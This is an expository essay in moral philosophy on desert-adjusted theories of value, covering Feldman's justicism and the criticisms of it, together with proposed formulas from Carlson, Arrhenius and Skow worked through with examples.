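# Desert-Adjusted Value: Theories in Which Outcomes Depend on What People Did, and How to Encode Them in a World-State

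## What desert is, and how it makes value depend on the past

In moral philosophy, desert means being worthy of something, good or bad, because of what one is or has done. In everyday talk, a student who wrote a good paper deserves a high grade, a criminal deserves a penalty, and someone who has had one misfortune after another deserves some luck. In *On Being Deserving*, McLeod (1995) counts desert among the concepts people use to evaluate the world, alongside rightness, beauty and rationality, and remarks that philosophers had given it far less attention than the others.

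Some of the interest in desert comes from people working on axiology. An axiology is a theory that ranks outcomes from better to worse. The simplest ones look only at welfare, meaning how well each person's life goes for that person. A desert-adjusted axiology also looks at what each person deserves, so an hour of happiness can improve the world a lot, a little or perhaps not at all, depending on who has it and what they did before. Skow states the motivating thought in *How to adjust utility for desert*: "It is better when people get what they deserve." Turning that thought into a theory is harder, starting with the question of what a desert claim contains.

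### The parts of a desert claim

A complete desert claim specifies who deserves something, what they deserve, and the feature of theirs that makes them deserve it, which philosophers call the desert base. In "the student deserves an A for her excellent paper," the base is her having written an excellent paper. Philosophers dispute whether desert itself relates all three items or only the person and the thing deserved, and Napoletano (2022) argues for the second view in *Desert Is a Dyadic Relation*. Some claims also specify who ought to provide the thing, how strongly the person deserves it, and when. For example, a taxpayer whose employer withheld too much last year deserves, throughout March, to get a refund on April 1.

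People deserve all sorts of things, including wages, apologies, contempt and prizes. The theories of value discussed here consider only deserved welfare. They give each person a desert level, a number for how much welfare that person deserves, which can be zero, or negative for someone who deserves to suffer. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desert* shows what this leaves out. My neighbour accidentally tears up some plants in my yard and so owes me an apology, but I don't care about the yard or the neighbour, and hearing the apology would not affect my welfare. If only deserved welfare counts, my getting the apology doesn't make the world better. One defence is that only moral desert bears on the value of a world, and that moral desert is always desert of welfare. Most writers on the subject assume something like this without arguing for it at length.

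Everyone agrees that the base for desert must be a feature the person really has, but this excludes very little. It may be true of an innocent man that punishing him would do a great deal of good, but he does not deserve punishment for it. A popular way to exclude his case is to require that people be responsible for whatever makes them deserving. Fred Feldman, the American philosopher whose theory the next section takes up, countered that diners poisoned by a careless restaurant deserve compensation, though all they did was eat there. A child who falls ill also deserves her parents' care. Deeds are the usual base for desert, but not the only one.

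Some philosophers distrust the idea of desert because it seems to require free will, which they doubt anyone has. McLeod replies that even people without free will could deserve compensation after an accident, or medical care when sick. This is a good reply for such cases, but it does much less to support a worker's claim that she deserves the larger share because she chose to work while someone else chose not to. Claims like hers are the ones that make value depend on what people did.

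Desert also differs from entitlement. A person is entitled to something when the rules of an existing institution assign it to them. For example, a customer whose kettle breaks is entitled to a refund if a written guarantee promises one. Desert doesn't depend on such rules. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a rich grandfather with two grandchildren, one wealthy and vicious, who never showed him any respect, and the other poor and kind. He leaves everything to the vicious one, who is legally entitled to the money but, most readers will feel, doesn't deserve it. Conversely, an athlete who trains for years and then sees the competition cancelled deserved a chance to compete, though no rule entitled her to one.

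There is good reason not to equate desert with entitlement, meaning whatever the institutions of a person's society assign to them. If the two were the same, a slave whom the rules send to the cotton fields because he is strong would deserve to be sent there. Equating desert with what an ideal institution would assign avoids this result, but it requires an account of what makes an institution ideal. If an institution is ideal because it gives people what they deserve, the explanation is circular.

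### Consequentialism and the objection from justice

An axiology ranks outcomes without specifying what anyone should do about them. Consequentialism, in its standard form, adds that the right act is the one with the best outcome. Ross (1930) separated the two in *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, observing that the utilitarian claim that we should produce as much pleasure as possible rests on two others: that whatever produces the most good is right, and that pleasure is the only thing good in itself. Someone can accept the first and reject the second, as a desert-adjusted consequentialist does.

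The match between happiness and virtue is an old candidate for a good other than pleasure. Leibniz wrote in 1697 of a law of justice by which each person has happiness in proportion to their virtue and their contribution to the common good, and he trusted God to enforce it in the afterlife. Kant made happiness in proportion to virtue part of his idea of the highest good. Ross, who was not a consequentialist, argued that this match is good by comparing two universes with the same amounts of virtue and vice, and of pleasure and pain. In the first, the virtuous are happy and the vicious are miserable, and in the second the reverse is true. Ross thought very few people would hesitate to call the first universe better, which the amounts of pleasure and pain cannot explain because they are the same in both.

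Ross's comparison is a problem for total utilitarianism, which says that an act is right if and only if it maximises the sum of people's welfare. Only the sum matters, so distributions with the same sum are equally good. Arrhenius (2007), in *Meritarian Axiologies and Distributive Justice*, illustrates this with apples, each standing for a unit of welfare. Giving Wlodek two and Ewa three is exactly as good as giving Wlodek three and Ewa two, or Wlodek five and Ewa none. Arrhenius notes in *Desert as Fit* that total utilitarianism even makes it a duty to move from an equal division to an unequal one if doing so would raise the total by a tiny amount.

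John Rawls gave this objection from justice its best-known statement in 1971. Feldman calls it the most profound moral objection to act utilitarianism, and *Adjusting utility for justice* (Feldman 1997) presents a stark version. The Haves have enjoyed themselves all their lives on goods they stole from the Have Nots, whom they treat cruelly. The Have Nots have struggled and suffered, and are decent to everybody, including the Haves. You can give some extra goods to one group or the other, and Feldman stipulates that either choice produces the same amount of pleasure. A utilitarian therefore has no reason to prefer the Have Nots, and must favour the Haves if they would enjoy the goods slightly more.

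The stipulation blocks a common utilitarian reply, which is that an extra pound usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one, so maximising the total favours the poor anyway. In Feldman's case, maximising the total does not favour the poor. But the case has a weakness as an argument for desert, because the Have Nots are worse off as well as more deserving. An egalitarian, or anyone who gives extra weight to the badly off, would give them the goods regardless of who stole from whom. Isolating the role of desert requires a case in which equality and desert support different distributions.

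### Ann and Bo

A state is a description of the world at one time, including who is there, what they have, how they feel, and what they remember. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions, past and future.

Suppose you are dividing ten units of welfare between Ann and Bo. One of them did the work last week and deserves eight units, and the other deserves two. (These numbers are stipulated. A theory of desert bases would have to explain why work should earn eight units and not seven.) Nothing in the room today shows who worked, nobody kept a note, and neither Ann nor Bo remembers or will ever find out.

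Two histories fit, one in which Ann worked last week and one in which Bo did. From this morning onward, they are identical except for whatever your choice changes. Three possible divisions come out as follows.

| Ann's share / Bo's share | Total welfare | If Ann did the work | If Bo did the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 10 | Both get what they deserve | Ann gets 6 too many, Bo 6 too few |
| 5 / 5 | 10 | Ann gets 3 too few, Bo 3 too many | Ann gets 3 too many, Bo 3 too few |
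| 2 / 8 | 10 | Ann gets 6 too few, Bo 6 too many | Both get what they deserve |

All three divisions total ten, so a total utilitarian has no preference among them. An egalitarian picks the middle row, whatever happened last week. Only someone who cares about desert needs to know which history is real, because the best division under one history is the worst of the three under the other.

Robert Nozick, the American political philosopher, used the term "current time-slice" for principles that assess a distribution at a given moment, without reference to the past (Schmidtz 2012, *Nozick*). Equal division and maximising the sum are both examples. Giving people what they deserve for their work is not, because it depends on what they did. Nozick's own theory of justice also depended on the past, but it looked at how people had come to be entitled to their holdings and made no use of desert.

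Philosophers call desert a backward-looking reason because of this dependence on last week. The reason for giving Ann eight units is that she worked, and it would be just as good a reason if the gift had no further effects. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, described a forward-looking reading without clearly endorsing it. On that reading, to say that a man deserves a reward for serving society is to say that rewarding him is expedient, since it will encourage him and others to serve again. This often agrees with ordinary desert, which may be why the two are easy to confuse, but each can support a punishment that the other does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a much-loved public figure who is guilty of something nobody believes he did. He deserves punishment even though punishing him would cause outrage and deter no one. In E. F. Carritt's 1947 example, hanging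 an innocent man whom everyone thinks guilty might stop a wave of cruel crimes, but he does not deserve to hang. In the case of Ann and Bo, the forward-looking reading gives no reason to treat the two histories differently, because any encouragement Ann got from eight units would be the same in both.

Philosophers disagree about whether a desert base must lie in the past. The usual principle is that you cannot deserve something for a feature you do not have yet, which would explain why it is wrong to punish people for crimes they are going to commit. But a future criminal already has one relevant feature, that of being someone who will commit the crime. Feldman has argued against the principle with counterexamples, which Saul Smilansky, among others, has not accepted. This disagreement does not affect the case of Ann and Bo, whose work is over. If Feldman is right, desert can depend on a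 history's future as well as its past.

A utilitarian can reject the example. Real work leaves traces, such as sore hands, a half-empty tin of paint, or a colleague who saw it. Our intuitions about fairness developed in a world with such traces, where rewarding workers gets more work done, and they may be no guide to a room without any. Utilitarians have made the same reply to other strange cases, notably the surgeon who could save five patients by cutting up a sixth. The reply has some force here, since the room is deliberately unrealistic. But restoring the traces doesn't obviously help the utilitarian. If Ann's hands were blistered, you would look at them to find out whether she had worked. The blisters would be evidence of the base, and if you learned that she got them from rowing, you would change your mind about the eight units.

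A consequentialist who keeps this intuition has a problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* defines the view as making rightness depend only on consequences, and not on such things as what happened before the act. This is part of the view's appeal, since nobody can change the past and worrying about it seems useless. For a classic utilitarian, breaking a promise is wrong because of how it affects people later, and the fact that someone once promised carries no weight of its own. But if an outcome consists only of what comes after the act, then giving Ann eight units has the same outcome whether or not she worked, and no ranking of outcomes can place one case above the other.

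## Feldman's desert-adjusted utilitarianism

Feldman gets around this problem by making what Ann deserves part of the outcome. His theory assigns value to the combination of the pleasure she enjoys and the pleasure she deserves, so her enjoying eight units while deserving eight differs in value from her enjoying eight while deserving two, even if both feel exactly the same to her. Either combination would occur after your choice, so a consequentialist can prefer one to the other without treating last week's work as a consequence of anything done today.

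Feldman set out this theory, which he called justicism, in two papers from 1995. In one of them, *Justice, Desert, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, he credits some of the underlying ideas to the philosopher Franz Brentano. Mainly for simplicity, he wrote the theory as a form of hedonism, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly. Any other account of welfare would also work.

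### How the theory works

An ordinary hedonist calculates the value of an episode of pleasure from its intensity and duration. Feldman adds a third variable, the amount of pleasure or pain the recipient deserves in that episode. The value of a life is the sum of the adjusted values of its episodes, and the value of a world is the sum of the values of its lives. Feldman (1997), introducing a reprint of the same paper, uses "totalism" for any view on which a world's value is the sum of what its inhabitants receive.

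Arrhenius reports that, on Feldman's considered view, value belongs to the compound of a person's pleasure or pain and her desert level, not to the pleasure or pain alone. Feldman holds elsewhere that an intrinsically good thing must be good because of how it is in itself, not because of its relation to something else. If the pleasure itself had value and desert changed how much, its value would depend on facts about the recipient's past, which would break this rule.

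Thomas Hurka, another philosopher of desert, objected that this leaves too little to feel bad about. If a criminal's deserved pain is a single good thing, we should simply be pleased when he suffers it, but Hurka thinks we should be both satisfied that justice is being done and pained by his suffering. Arrhenius doesn't find the objection decisive, because we can still be sorry that the pain is bad for the criminal, whatever its effect on the value of the world. That seems right, and most of the problems with Feldman's theory come from its numbers.

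Feldman's open-ended list of desert bases includes moral worthiness, rights and legitimate claims, past conscientious effort, and having already received too much or too little pleasure or pain. Ann is deserving because of her effort. But someone who spent years ill through nobody's fault also deserves more pleasure now than she otherwise would, so on this theory value depends on what happened to people as well as on what they did. Carlson (1997), in *Consequentialism, Distribution and Desert*, notes that Feldman also allows a person's future pleasures and pains to affect her desert.

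The Have Nots deserve the stolen goods because they are decent, have a claim to them and have suffered. An egalitarian would favour them for their suffering alone, but Feldman can count it as one more reason why they deserve the goods. This makes his theory more flexible, but it also makes it harder to tell from such cases whether we care about what people did or only about their deprivation.

Desert is positive when a person deserves pleasure, negative when she deserves pain, and neutral when she deserves neither. Feldman's six principles cover each combination of desert with pleasure or pain.

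| The recipient's desert | Effect on the goodness of pleasure | Effect on the badness of pain |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Enhances it | Enhances it |
| Neutral | Leaves it unchanged | Leaves it unchanged |
| Negative | Mitigates it | Mitigates it |

These principles let Feldman answer the objection from justice. The same amount of pleasure is worth more in the lives of the Have Nots than in those of the Haves, so a consequentialist has to give the Have Nots the goods, even though the total pleasure is the same either way.

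The word "mitigates" leaves open how far the adjustment goes. In *Explaining the Geometry of Desert*, Feit and Kershnar describe two versions that Feldman considered. In the milder one, when a person deserves pain, their pleasure is worth nothing and their pain is not bad. In the more extreme one, their pleasure can make the world worse and their pain can make it better. Feldman calls this reversal "transvaluation." In his example, a person deserves ten units of pain and receives exactly ten, which adds 2.5 to the value of the world.

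### Merit or fit

Feldman stated his view in prose and illustrative graphs, without an equation, as Skarsaune points out in *Deservingness Transfers*. But he gave figures for particular cases, which can be used to check the principles. The first row below follows from his principle about neutral desert, and the other rows use figures he gave.

| Pleasure deserved | Pleasure received | Value |
|---|---|---|
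| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 100 | 1 | −49 |
| 100 | 0 | −50 |

Feldman's figures conflict with the principle that positive desert enhances the goodness of pleasure. Let V(p, d) be the value of a life with p units of pleasure, led by someone who deserves d units. In Arrhenius's precise version of the principle, if p is positive and d₁ > d₂ ≥ 0, then V(p, d₁) > V(p, d₂), so more desert always means more value for a given amount of pleasure. But Feldman has V(1, 1) = 2 and V(1, 100) = −49, so a life with one unit of pleasure is worth 51 points less when the person deserves 100 units than when they deserve one.

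The principle still fails even if it is about how much a unit of pleasure adds, and the −49 mostly measures how much less the person got than they deserved. For someone who deserves 100, the first unit of pleasure raises the value from −50 to −49, a gain of 1. The first unit also adds 1 for someone who deserves nothing, so positive desert hasn't enhanced the value of pleasure here. Desert can't be a simple multiplier either. Doubling would explain the 2, the 20 and the 200, but no multiplier turns zero units of pleasure into −50.

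Persson (1997), in *Ambiguities in Feldman's Desert-adjusted Values*, explained the conflict by distinguishing two ideas in Feldman's papers. On the merit idea, a pleasure is worth more the more deserving its recipient is. On the fit idea, value lies in how closely what a person gets matches what she deserves. The two are easy to confuse because both count it as good when a very deserving person is very happy. They disagree when a very deserving person has almost nothing. Her one small pleasure is especially valuable on the merit idea, but on the fit idea what she gets falls far short of what she deserves. The six principles mostly express the merit idea, and the −49 only makes sense on the fit idea.

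Persson also considered a combination of the two, and rejected all three readings. One of his reasons was that justice involves comparing people with each other, and none of the readings does this. Feldman's theory evaluates each recipient separately and adds up the results. If two equally deserving people get different amounts, the theory counts how each is doing but does not separately count the fact that one got more.

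Carlson and Arrhenius both favored the fit idea. In *Future Generations* (2000), Arrhenius rewrote Feldman's principles to express it. In his version, positive desert enhances the goodness of a pleasure when the person gets roughly what she deserves, and mitigates it when she gets clearly less or clearly more. This agrees with Feldman's remark that extra pleasure has "decreasing marginal intrinsic value" once a person has more than she deserves.

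The principles about neutral desert also look wrong on the fit idea. Someone who deserves nothing and gets ten units of pleasure has ten more than she deserves, so her pleasure should not keep its full value. *Feldman's Desert-Adjusted Utilitarianism and Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2003) reports that Feldman confirmed in personal communication that his original formulation of these two principles was confused.

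### Does it favour just distributions?

Carlson proposed two requirements for any consequentialist theory meant to answer the objection from justice, and Feldman's theory fails both. First, when there is exactly enough pleasure to give everyone what they deserve, doing so must be better than any other way of distributing it. Second, when everyone deserves the same, an equal distribution of a given amount of pleasure must be better than an unequal one. Both requirements hold the total fixed, so nobody can defend a departure from justice by pointing to a gain in pleasure.

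The principles about neutral desert are enough to make the theory fail. Take two people who each deserve nothing. If they both get nothing, the total value is zero. If one gets ten units of pleasure and the other ten units of pain, neutral desert leaves both amounts unadjusted, and the total is 10 − 10, also zero. On this theory the two outcomes are equally good, even though the first gives both people exactly what they deserve and treats them equally.

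Feldman's concession about neutral desert removes this example, but it doesn't help the merit idea. Suppose Ann deserves eight units of pleasure and Bo deserves two. Because Ann is so deserving, each unit she receives counts for twice its ordinary value, while each of Bo's counts for 1.2 times. (The multipliers are made up, and any pair that favours Ann will do.) Giving them what they deserve is worth 16 + 2.4 = 18.4, but giving Ann all ten units is worth 20. Such a theory implies that we should take away the two units Bo has earned because Ann has earned more, even though total pleasure doesn't rise.

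Carlson uses Feldman's own figures to object to his theory. Two people each deserve 100 units, and there are only 100 units to give out. If one gets everything, the total value is 200 − 50 = 150. The value of an equal split has to be read from Feldman's graph. Carlson reads it as about 60 for someone who deserves 100 and gets 50, so the equal split is worth about 120. On Feldman's theory, then, it is better to give one of two equally deserving people everything and the other nothing. Ordinary utilitarianism is indifferent between the two distributions, so Feldman's adjustment makes the verdict worse in this case.

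Peter Vallentyne, another critic, read the same graph as assigning a value of 75 to 50 units. On that reading, the equal split is worth 150, so the two distributions tie. A tie would still violate the second requirement, but less seriously.

Feldman's stated figures are enough to refute him on this point, without the graph. For someone who deserves 100, the first unit of pleasure adds 1, since it takes the value from −50 to −49. If no later unit added more than the one before it, a hundred units could add at most 100, and getting everything she deserved would be worth at most 50. Feldman puts it at 200, so some unit must add more than the one before it. Suppose the thirtieth adds more than the twenty-ninth. Then if two such people have 29 units each, moving a unit from one to the other improves the world.

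Feldman called his choice of numbers "somewhat arbitrary," so it would be unfair to judge his theory by them alone. A different curve might avoid the problem, and Carlson and Arrhenius both later proposed their own formulas. But the figures show that whether adjusting for desert favours just distributions depends on the shape of the curve.

Vallentyne (1995), in *Taking Justice Too Seriously*, suggested a distinction that bears on the shape. A person's absolute desert is the highest level of welfare she fully deserves, and her marginal desert is how much she deserves a particular increment of welfare. If her absolute desert is five, Vallentyne finds it natural to think that she deserves the step from zero to one more than the step from four to five. This would be a reason to give the next unit to whichever of two equally deserving people has less. Carlson replies that the resulting theory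 still fails his requirements, because Vallentyne accepts Feldman's principles about neutral desert, which imply that giving both people nothing and giving one pleasure and the other pain are equally good.

Vallentyne's larger complaint was that justice belongs in the theory of right action, in the form of rights, rather than in the theory of value. Traditional utilitarianism makes it obligatory to torture an innocent person if this increases other people's happiness by more than it decreases hers. A right not to be tortured rules this out, whereas a desert adjustment only makes her pain count for more in the total, where enough happiness for others could still outweigh it.

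Cooley (2000), in *Readjusting Utility for Justice*, similarly concluded that Feldman may escape the exact counterexamples used against other utilitarians, but not modified versions of them. Cooley examined Feldman's axiology together with Feldman's theory of right action, world utilitarianism, on which people should do what they do in the best possible worlds open to them.

Suppose that torturing an innocent woman lowers the adjusted value of the world by 1,000. On Feldman's figures, giving one unit of pleasure to someone who deserves one and would otherwise get nothing adds at least 2. If the torture secures such a unit for each of 501 people, it makes the world better, so on Feldman's theory you ought to do it. Adjusting for the woman's desert raises the number of beneficiaries needed to justify the torture, but enough of them would still justify it. A committed consequentialist may accept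 this, since the stakes could be enormous. But it is a poor answer to someone who objects that utilitarians would torture an innocent person for a large enough sum of small pleasures.

### People who have done nothing yet

Feldman also used desert to answer Derek Parfit's 1984 question of how many people there should ever be, which has little to do with rewards and punishments. A utilitarian who adds up welfare will choose whatever number makes the total largest. This leads to what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population would be better, even though everyone in it has a life barely worth living. For example, ten billion people with 100 units of pleasure each have a trillion units in total, so slightly more than a trillion people with one unit each have a higher total.

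Feldman's solution is to assume that people deserve 100 units of happiness, a modest level, "merely in virtue of being people." The ten billion happy people get what they deserve and count for 200 each, or two trillion in total. Everyone in the crowded world deserves 100 but gets one, and so counts for −49, which means that adding more of them makes that world worse. In effect, a new life has to contain a certain amount of happiness before it improves the world, and on either reading of Feldman's graph that amount is between one unit and fifty.

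This is a neat result, but it changes what desert is. A newborn has made no effort, acquired no character and suffered no shortfall. She deserves her 100 units only because she is a person, and her later actions can only raise or lower a level she did nothing to reach. Anyone who thinks people must be responsible for their desert bases will reject this, since nobody is responsible for being a person. Feldman denies that such responsibility is required, and his example of the poisoned diners gives him some support, though the diners at least had something done to them. Feit and Kershnar, who tentatively adopt his solution, suggest that people may start life with a connection to values such as empathy and kindness, and deserve a decent level of welfare until they break it.

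Arrhenius finds the idea of a basic level of deserved happiness compelling, but he objects that the repugnant conclusion returns as soon as people's desert levels differ. If each person in the crowded world deserves only one unit and gets it, each life is worth 2 on Feldman's figures, and more than a trillion such lives are better than the ten billion happy ones. Feldman considered a world with a billion billion of these people and valued it at two billion billion, making it a million times as good as the happy world.

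One of Feldman's two replies was that it's not clear we should find this world repugnant, since its inhabitants deserve far less than we do and all of them have exactly what they should have. Arrhenius answers that people find it hard to accept that the crowded world is better than the happy one, not that the crowded world is horrible in itself. If anything, low desert makes this harder to accept, because the crowded world's inhabitants are presumably less worthy as well as less happy.

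Feldman also replied that the description may be incoherent. If everyone deserves 100 just for being a person, people who deserve only 1 must have done something wrong, and the calculation has left out the evil of what they did. Arrhenius thinks the calculation already includes that evil, through their low desert and low welfare. He imagines a world where nobody cooperates, which makes people both undeserving and badly off. Feldman's reply is also hard to reconcile with his own totalism. If a world's value is the sum of what its inhabitants receive, adjusted for desert, the evil of a deed cannot be counted separately.

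Feldman might still object that the comparison is unfair, because Parfit asked about populations that differ only in size and welfare, and these differ in desert too. Arrhenius replies that, if fit is what matters, a fair comparison holds constant the total value that comes from fit. Each of the ten billion happy people is worth 200, of which 100 comes from getting what they deserve, so their total from fit is a trillion. Each person who deserves one unit of pleasure and gets it is worth 2, of which 1 comes from fit, so a trillion of them also have a trillion from fit. The two populations have the same total pleasure as well, so they are equally good. If one more person joins the crowded world, deserving nothing and having one unit of pleasure, the total from fit stays the same, but her pleasure makes that world better.

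This last step uses the principle about neutral desert that Feldman gave up, but Arrhenius points out in his 2003 paper that the step also works without it, by adding a group of people whose positive and negative contributions from fit cancel out.

Even if everyone does deserve 100, the theory has another result that Arrhenius finds perplexing. Someone who deserves 100 and lives in terrible pain must count for less than −50, the value for someone who gets nothing. Suppose she counts for −490. People who each have one unit of pleasure count for −49, so eleven of them count for −539. If you had to add either one person in torment or eleven people whose lives are slightly good, then on this theory you should add the one in torment. The same holds however bad the torment is, as long as the other group is large enough.

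Deserved suffering causes a further problem. If a person who deserves ten units of pain and gets them adds 2.5 to the value of the world, then you can improve the world by adding evildoers and punishing them. Feldman said the figure expressed the retributivist intuition that it is sometimes good for bad people to be punished. Arrhenius thinks it distorts that intuition, because a retributivist believes a punished crime is better than an unpunished one but would still prefer no crime at all. Feldman suggested in places that deserved pain might be worth zero instead, in which case adding the evildoers would not improve the world. Feit and Kershnar go further and give the life of anyone who deserves to suffer a value below zero, however much that person suffers or enjoys, because they think an empty world would be better than one containing only such people.

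## Formulas that combine welfare with desert, and the tests they face

A formula for desert-adjusted value prevents disagreements like the one between Carlson and Vallentyne over how to read Feldman's graph. It takes two numbers for each person, her welfare w and the welfare d she deserves, and returns V(w, d), the amount her situation adds to the value of the outcome. The value of the outcome is the sum of these amounts. The problem, according to Skow, is that qualitative ideas about desert are easy to come by and too many functions would fit them, an "embarrassment of riches".

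Putting w and d on one scale requires substantial assumptions. Arrhenius (2007) points out that ranking people by how deserving they are does not tell us how much welfare each of them deserves. As far as he knew, no defender of these theories had shown how to derive the amounts from the ranking. He calls this a weakness of all these theories but sets it aside. He also assumes that welfare and desert each have a true zero, because otherwise it would be meaningless to say that a person has half of what she deserves.

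### Three proposals

Carlson's formula, as Arrhenius restates it, has one rule for people who have at least what they deserve and another for people who have less:

V(w, d) = d + (w − d)ᵏ if w ≥ d, where 0 < k < 1

V(w, d) = d − (d − w)ᵐ if w < d, where m > 1

Someone who has exactly what she deserves counts for d. Each further unit of excess adds less than the one before, and each further unit of shortfall subtracts more. If k is ½ and m is 2, for example, an excess of four units adds 2 and a shortfall of four subtracts 16. The values Arrhenius works out from the formula are correct only if k and m are exponents rather than multipliers. He finds that someone who deserves 2 and has 1 counts for exactly 1. This is true for any exponent, because her shortfall is 1 and 1 to any power is 1, but a multiplier above 1 would give a lower value.

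Arrhenius's own theory adds two separate values:

V(w, d) = w + F(w, d)

Here F is the value of the fit between what a person has and what she deserves. He doesn't give a formula for F, but he gives two principles it must obey. First, for a given desert level, a smaller gap between w and d means a higher fit value, and equal gaps above and below d have the same fit value. Someone who deserves three has the same fit value with two as with four, but she adds more to the outcome's value with four because her welfare is higher. Second, closing the gap by a given amount adds more fit value when the gap is larger. For someone who deserves ten, going from three to four adds more fit value than going from four to five.

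He adds the two values mainly because addition is simple. He could also multiply them, but then anyone with zero welfare would count for zero, however much she deserved.

Skow's function is a single expression, for people whose welfare and desert are both positive:

V(w, d) = k·d·ln[(e/2)(1 + w/d)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e, about 2.718, is its base. The constant k, which is unrelated to Carlson's, converts units of welfare into units of value and can be set to 1 for most purposes. Dividing e by 2 makes the logarithm equal 1 when w = d, so a person who has exactly what she deserves counts for kd. This form is a reconstruction based on Skarsaune, who explains what the constants in Skow's equation do and calculates four values from it. The expression above fits that explanation and reproduces all four values, including 4.0 for someone who deserves ten and has one, and 2.7 for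 someone who deserves one and has ten.

Feldman assigns −49 to someone who deserves 100 and has one unit of welfare. Skow's function assigns her about 32, and still about 31 if her welfare falls almost to nothing. Skarsaune observes that the function seems to place some value on being deserving, whatever a person gets. This would matter if the function were used to compare populations of different sizes. If everyone deserves 100, about 32 billion people with one unit each would outweigh ten billion with 100 each, far fewer than ordinary utilitarianism requires. Feldman's answer to Parfit depended on the large negative value, so it does not work with Skow's function.

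### Ann and Bo again

Ann deserves eight units, Bo deserves two, and there are ten to divide. With k set to 1, Skow's function gives these values:

| Ann's share / Bo's share | Ann counts for | Bo counts for | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 / 2 | 8.00 | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| 10 / 0 | 8.94 | 0.61 | 9.56 |
| 5 / 5 | 6.34 | 3.12 | 9.46 |
| 2 / 8 | 4.24 | 3.83 | 8.07 |

(The totals come from unrounded values, and Bo's zero is the limit as his welfare shrinks.) Giving both people what they deserve comes first. Giving Ann everything comes second, slightly ahead of an equal split. She gets two units more than she deserves when she gets everything, and three too few in the equal split. But Bo did deserve something, and some people will think that leaving him with nothing is a worse injustice than giving Ann five units for work that deserved eight.

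The result generalises to totals other than ten. By how much does V rise if a person gets a little more welfare? Differentiating with respect to w gives

k / (1 + w/d)

This marginal value is k for someone who has nothing and k/2 for someone who has exactly what she deserves, and it falls towards zero beyond that. It depends only on the ratio w/d, the fraction of her desert that the person already has. If Ann has a larger fraction than Bo, a little more welfare is worth more if it goes to Bo, so moving a little from Ann to him improves the outcome. No such transfer helps once everyone has the same fraction, and because the marginal value always falls as welfare rises, that division is the best one. If the total to be shared is W and the desert levels add up to D, each person should get d × W/D. With five units to share, Ann should get four and Bo one. With twenty, Ann should get sixteen and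 Bo four.

So the function favours shares in proportion to desert, although nothing in it compares Ann with Bo. Hurka makes the same point about his own theory in *Desert Holistic and Individualistic* (2014). Each person has a curve, which falls further below zero for more virtuous people when they get nothing. These curves favour proportionate distributions without valuing proportion as such. Belardinelli (2020), in *Comparative and non-comparative aspects of desert-adjusted axiologies*, argues that Feldman's and Arrhenius's theories do not secure proportional shares, but that some functions that evaluate each person separately do. This partly answers Persson's complaint about missing comparisons, since at least some of them can come from the shape of the curve.

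Proportional shares make sense only when everyone deserves something positive. Suppose Cy deserves ten units of welfare and Di deserves to suffer five, so together they deserve a total of five, but the total available is ten. Proportional shares would then be twice what each deserves, so Cy would get twenty and Di would suffer ten. The larger total would make Di worse off. Belardinelli responds by arguing for a scale on which welfare is always positive. Skow's function avoids the problem by excluding people like Di, so it can't express the retributivist idea that some people deserve to suffer.

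### Exact desert and equal shares

Carlson requires that the best distribution give people exactly what they deserve when the total allows it, and equal shares when they are equally deserving. Feldman's theory failed these two requirements. Skow's function meets them because it ranks proportional shares best, and proportional shares match what people deserve when W = D and are equal when everyone deserves the same.

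Arrhenius's theory also meets both. When total welfare is fixed, only fit can make a difference, and each person's fit value is highest when she has exactly what she deserves. For equal shares, he shows that it is always better to give two equally deserving people their average. If both are well below their desert level, averaging helps the one with the larger gap at the expense of the one with the smaller gap, and his second principle makes the gain larger than the loss. The same reasoning works in reverse if both are well above it. If they are on opposite sides at roughly equal distances, averaging brings them both closer to it.

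The result for two people extends to any number. Suppose four people deserve the same and have 10, 8, 6 and 4 units. Averaging the top pair and the bottom pair gives 9, 9, 5 and 5. Averaging each 9 with a 5 then gives everyone 7. Each step is an improvement, so the equal distribution is better than the original.

Carlson's formula gives the intended result in the case he brought against Feldman, in which two people each deserve 100 units and there are only 100 to share. With k = ½ and m = 2, an equal split is worth 2 × (100 − 50²) = −4,800, which is better than giving everything to one of them, worth 100 + (100 − 100²) = −9,800.

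But it goes wrong when people are close to their desert level. If Ann gets 8.25 units and Bo gets 1.75, Ann's excess of a quarter adds ½ (the square root of ¼), while Bo's shortfall of a quarter subtracts only 1/16. The total is 10.44, more than the 10 they get from having exactly what they deserve. This happens with any gap smaller than one unit, whatever the exponents, because a number between 0 and 1 gets larger when raised to a power below 1 and smaller when raised to a power above 1.

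The size of a unit is arbitrary, so such gaps can't be dismissed as too small to matter. Measured in tenths of a unit, Ann deserves 80 and gets 82.5, while Bo deserves 20 and gets 17.5. The total is 95.3, which is now less than 100, so changing only the unit has reversed the ranking.

Using k and m as multipliers would fix this. Moving a unit of welfare from someone below her desert level to someone at or above hers would then lower the total value by m − k, so giving everyone exactly what they deserve would always rank highest. But the formula would fail the second requirement. If two people each deserve 100 and share 100, their shortfalls add up to 100 however they divide it, so a formula that subtracts the same amount for every missing unit gives an equal split the same value as giving one of them everything. A curve that favours equal shares has to keep getting flatter as welfare rises,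 below, at and above the desert level.

### Half of two, or ninety-nine of a hundred

Suppose you can give one unit of welfare to one of two people. The first has 1 unit and deserves 2, and the second has 99 and deserves 100, so each is one unit short. Arrhenius thinks you should give it to the first, because she has only half of what she deserves, while the second has almost all of it.

He uses the case to reject a stronger version of his first principle, on which fit value depends only on the size of the gap, no matter how much a person deserves. On that version, closing a one-unit gap is worth the same in both cases, so you would have no reason to prefer the first person. The version has some appeal, because justice is perfectly done when someone gets exactly what she deserves, and it is natural to think that perfect justice has the same value for everyone. Carlson's formula also gives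 no reason to prefer the first person, since either gift adds exactly 1. Arrhenius's two official principles apply only to comparisons between lives with the same desert level, so a complete theory would have to add something to settle which person to prefer.

Under Skow's function, the extra unit adds slightly more value if it goes to the first person (0.58) than if it goes to the second (0.50). The difference is small because the value of a little more welfare falls only by half as a person goes from having nothing to having everything she deserves.

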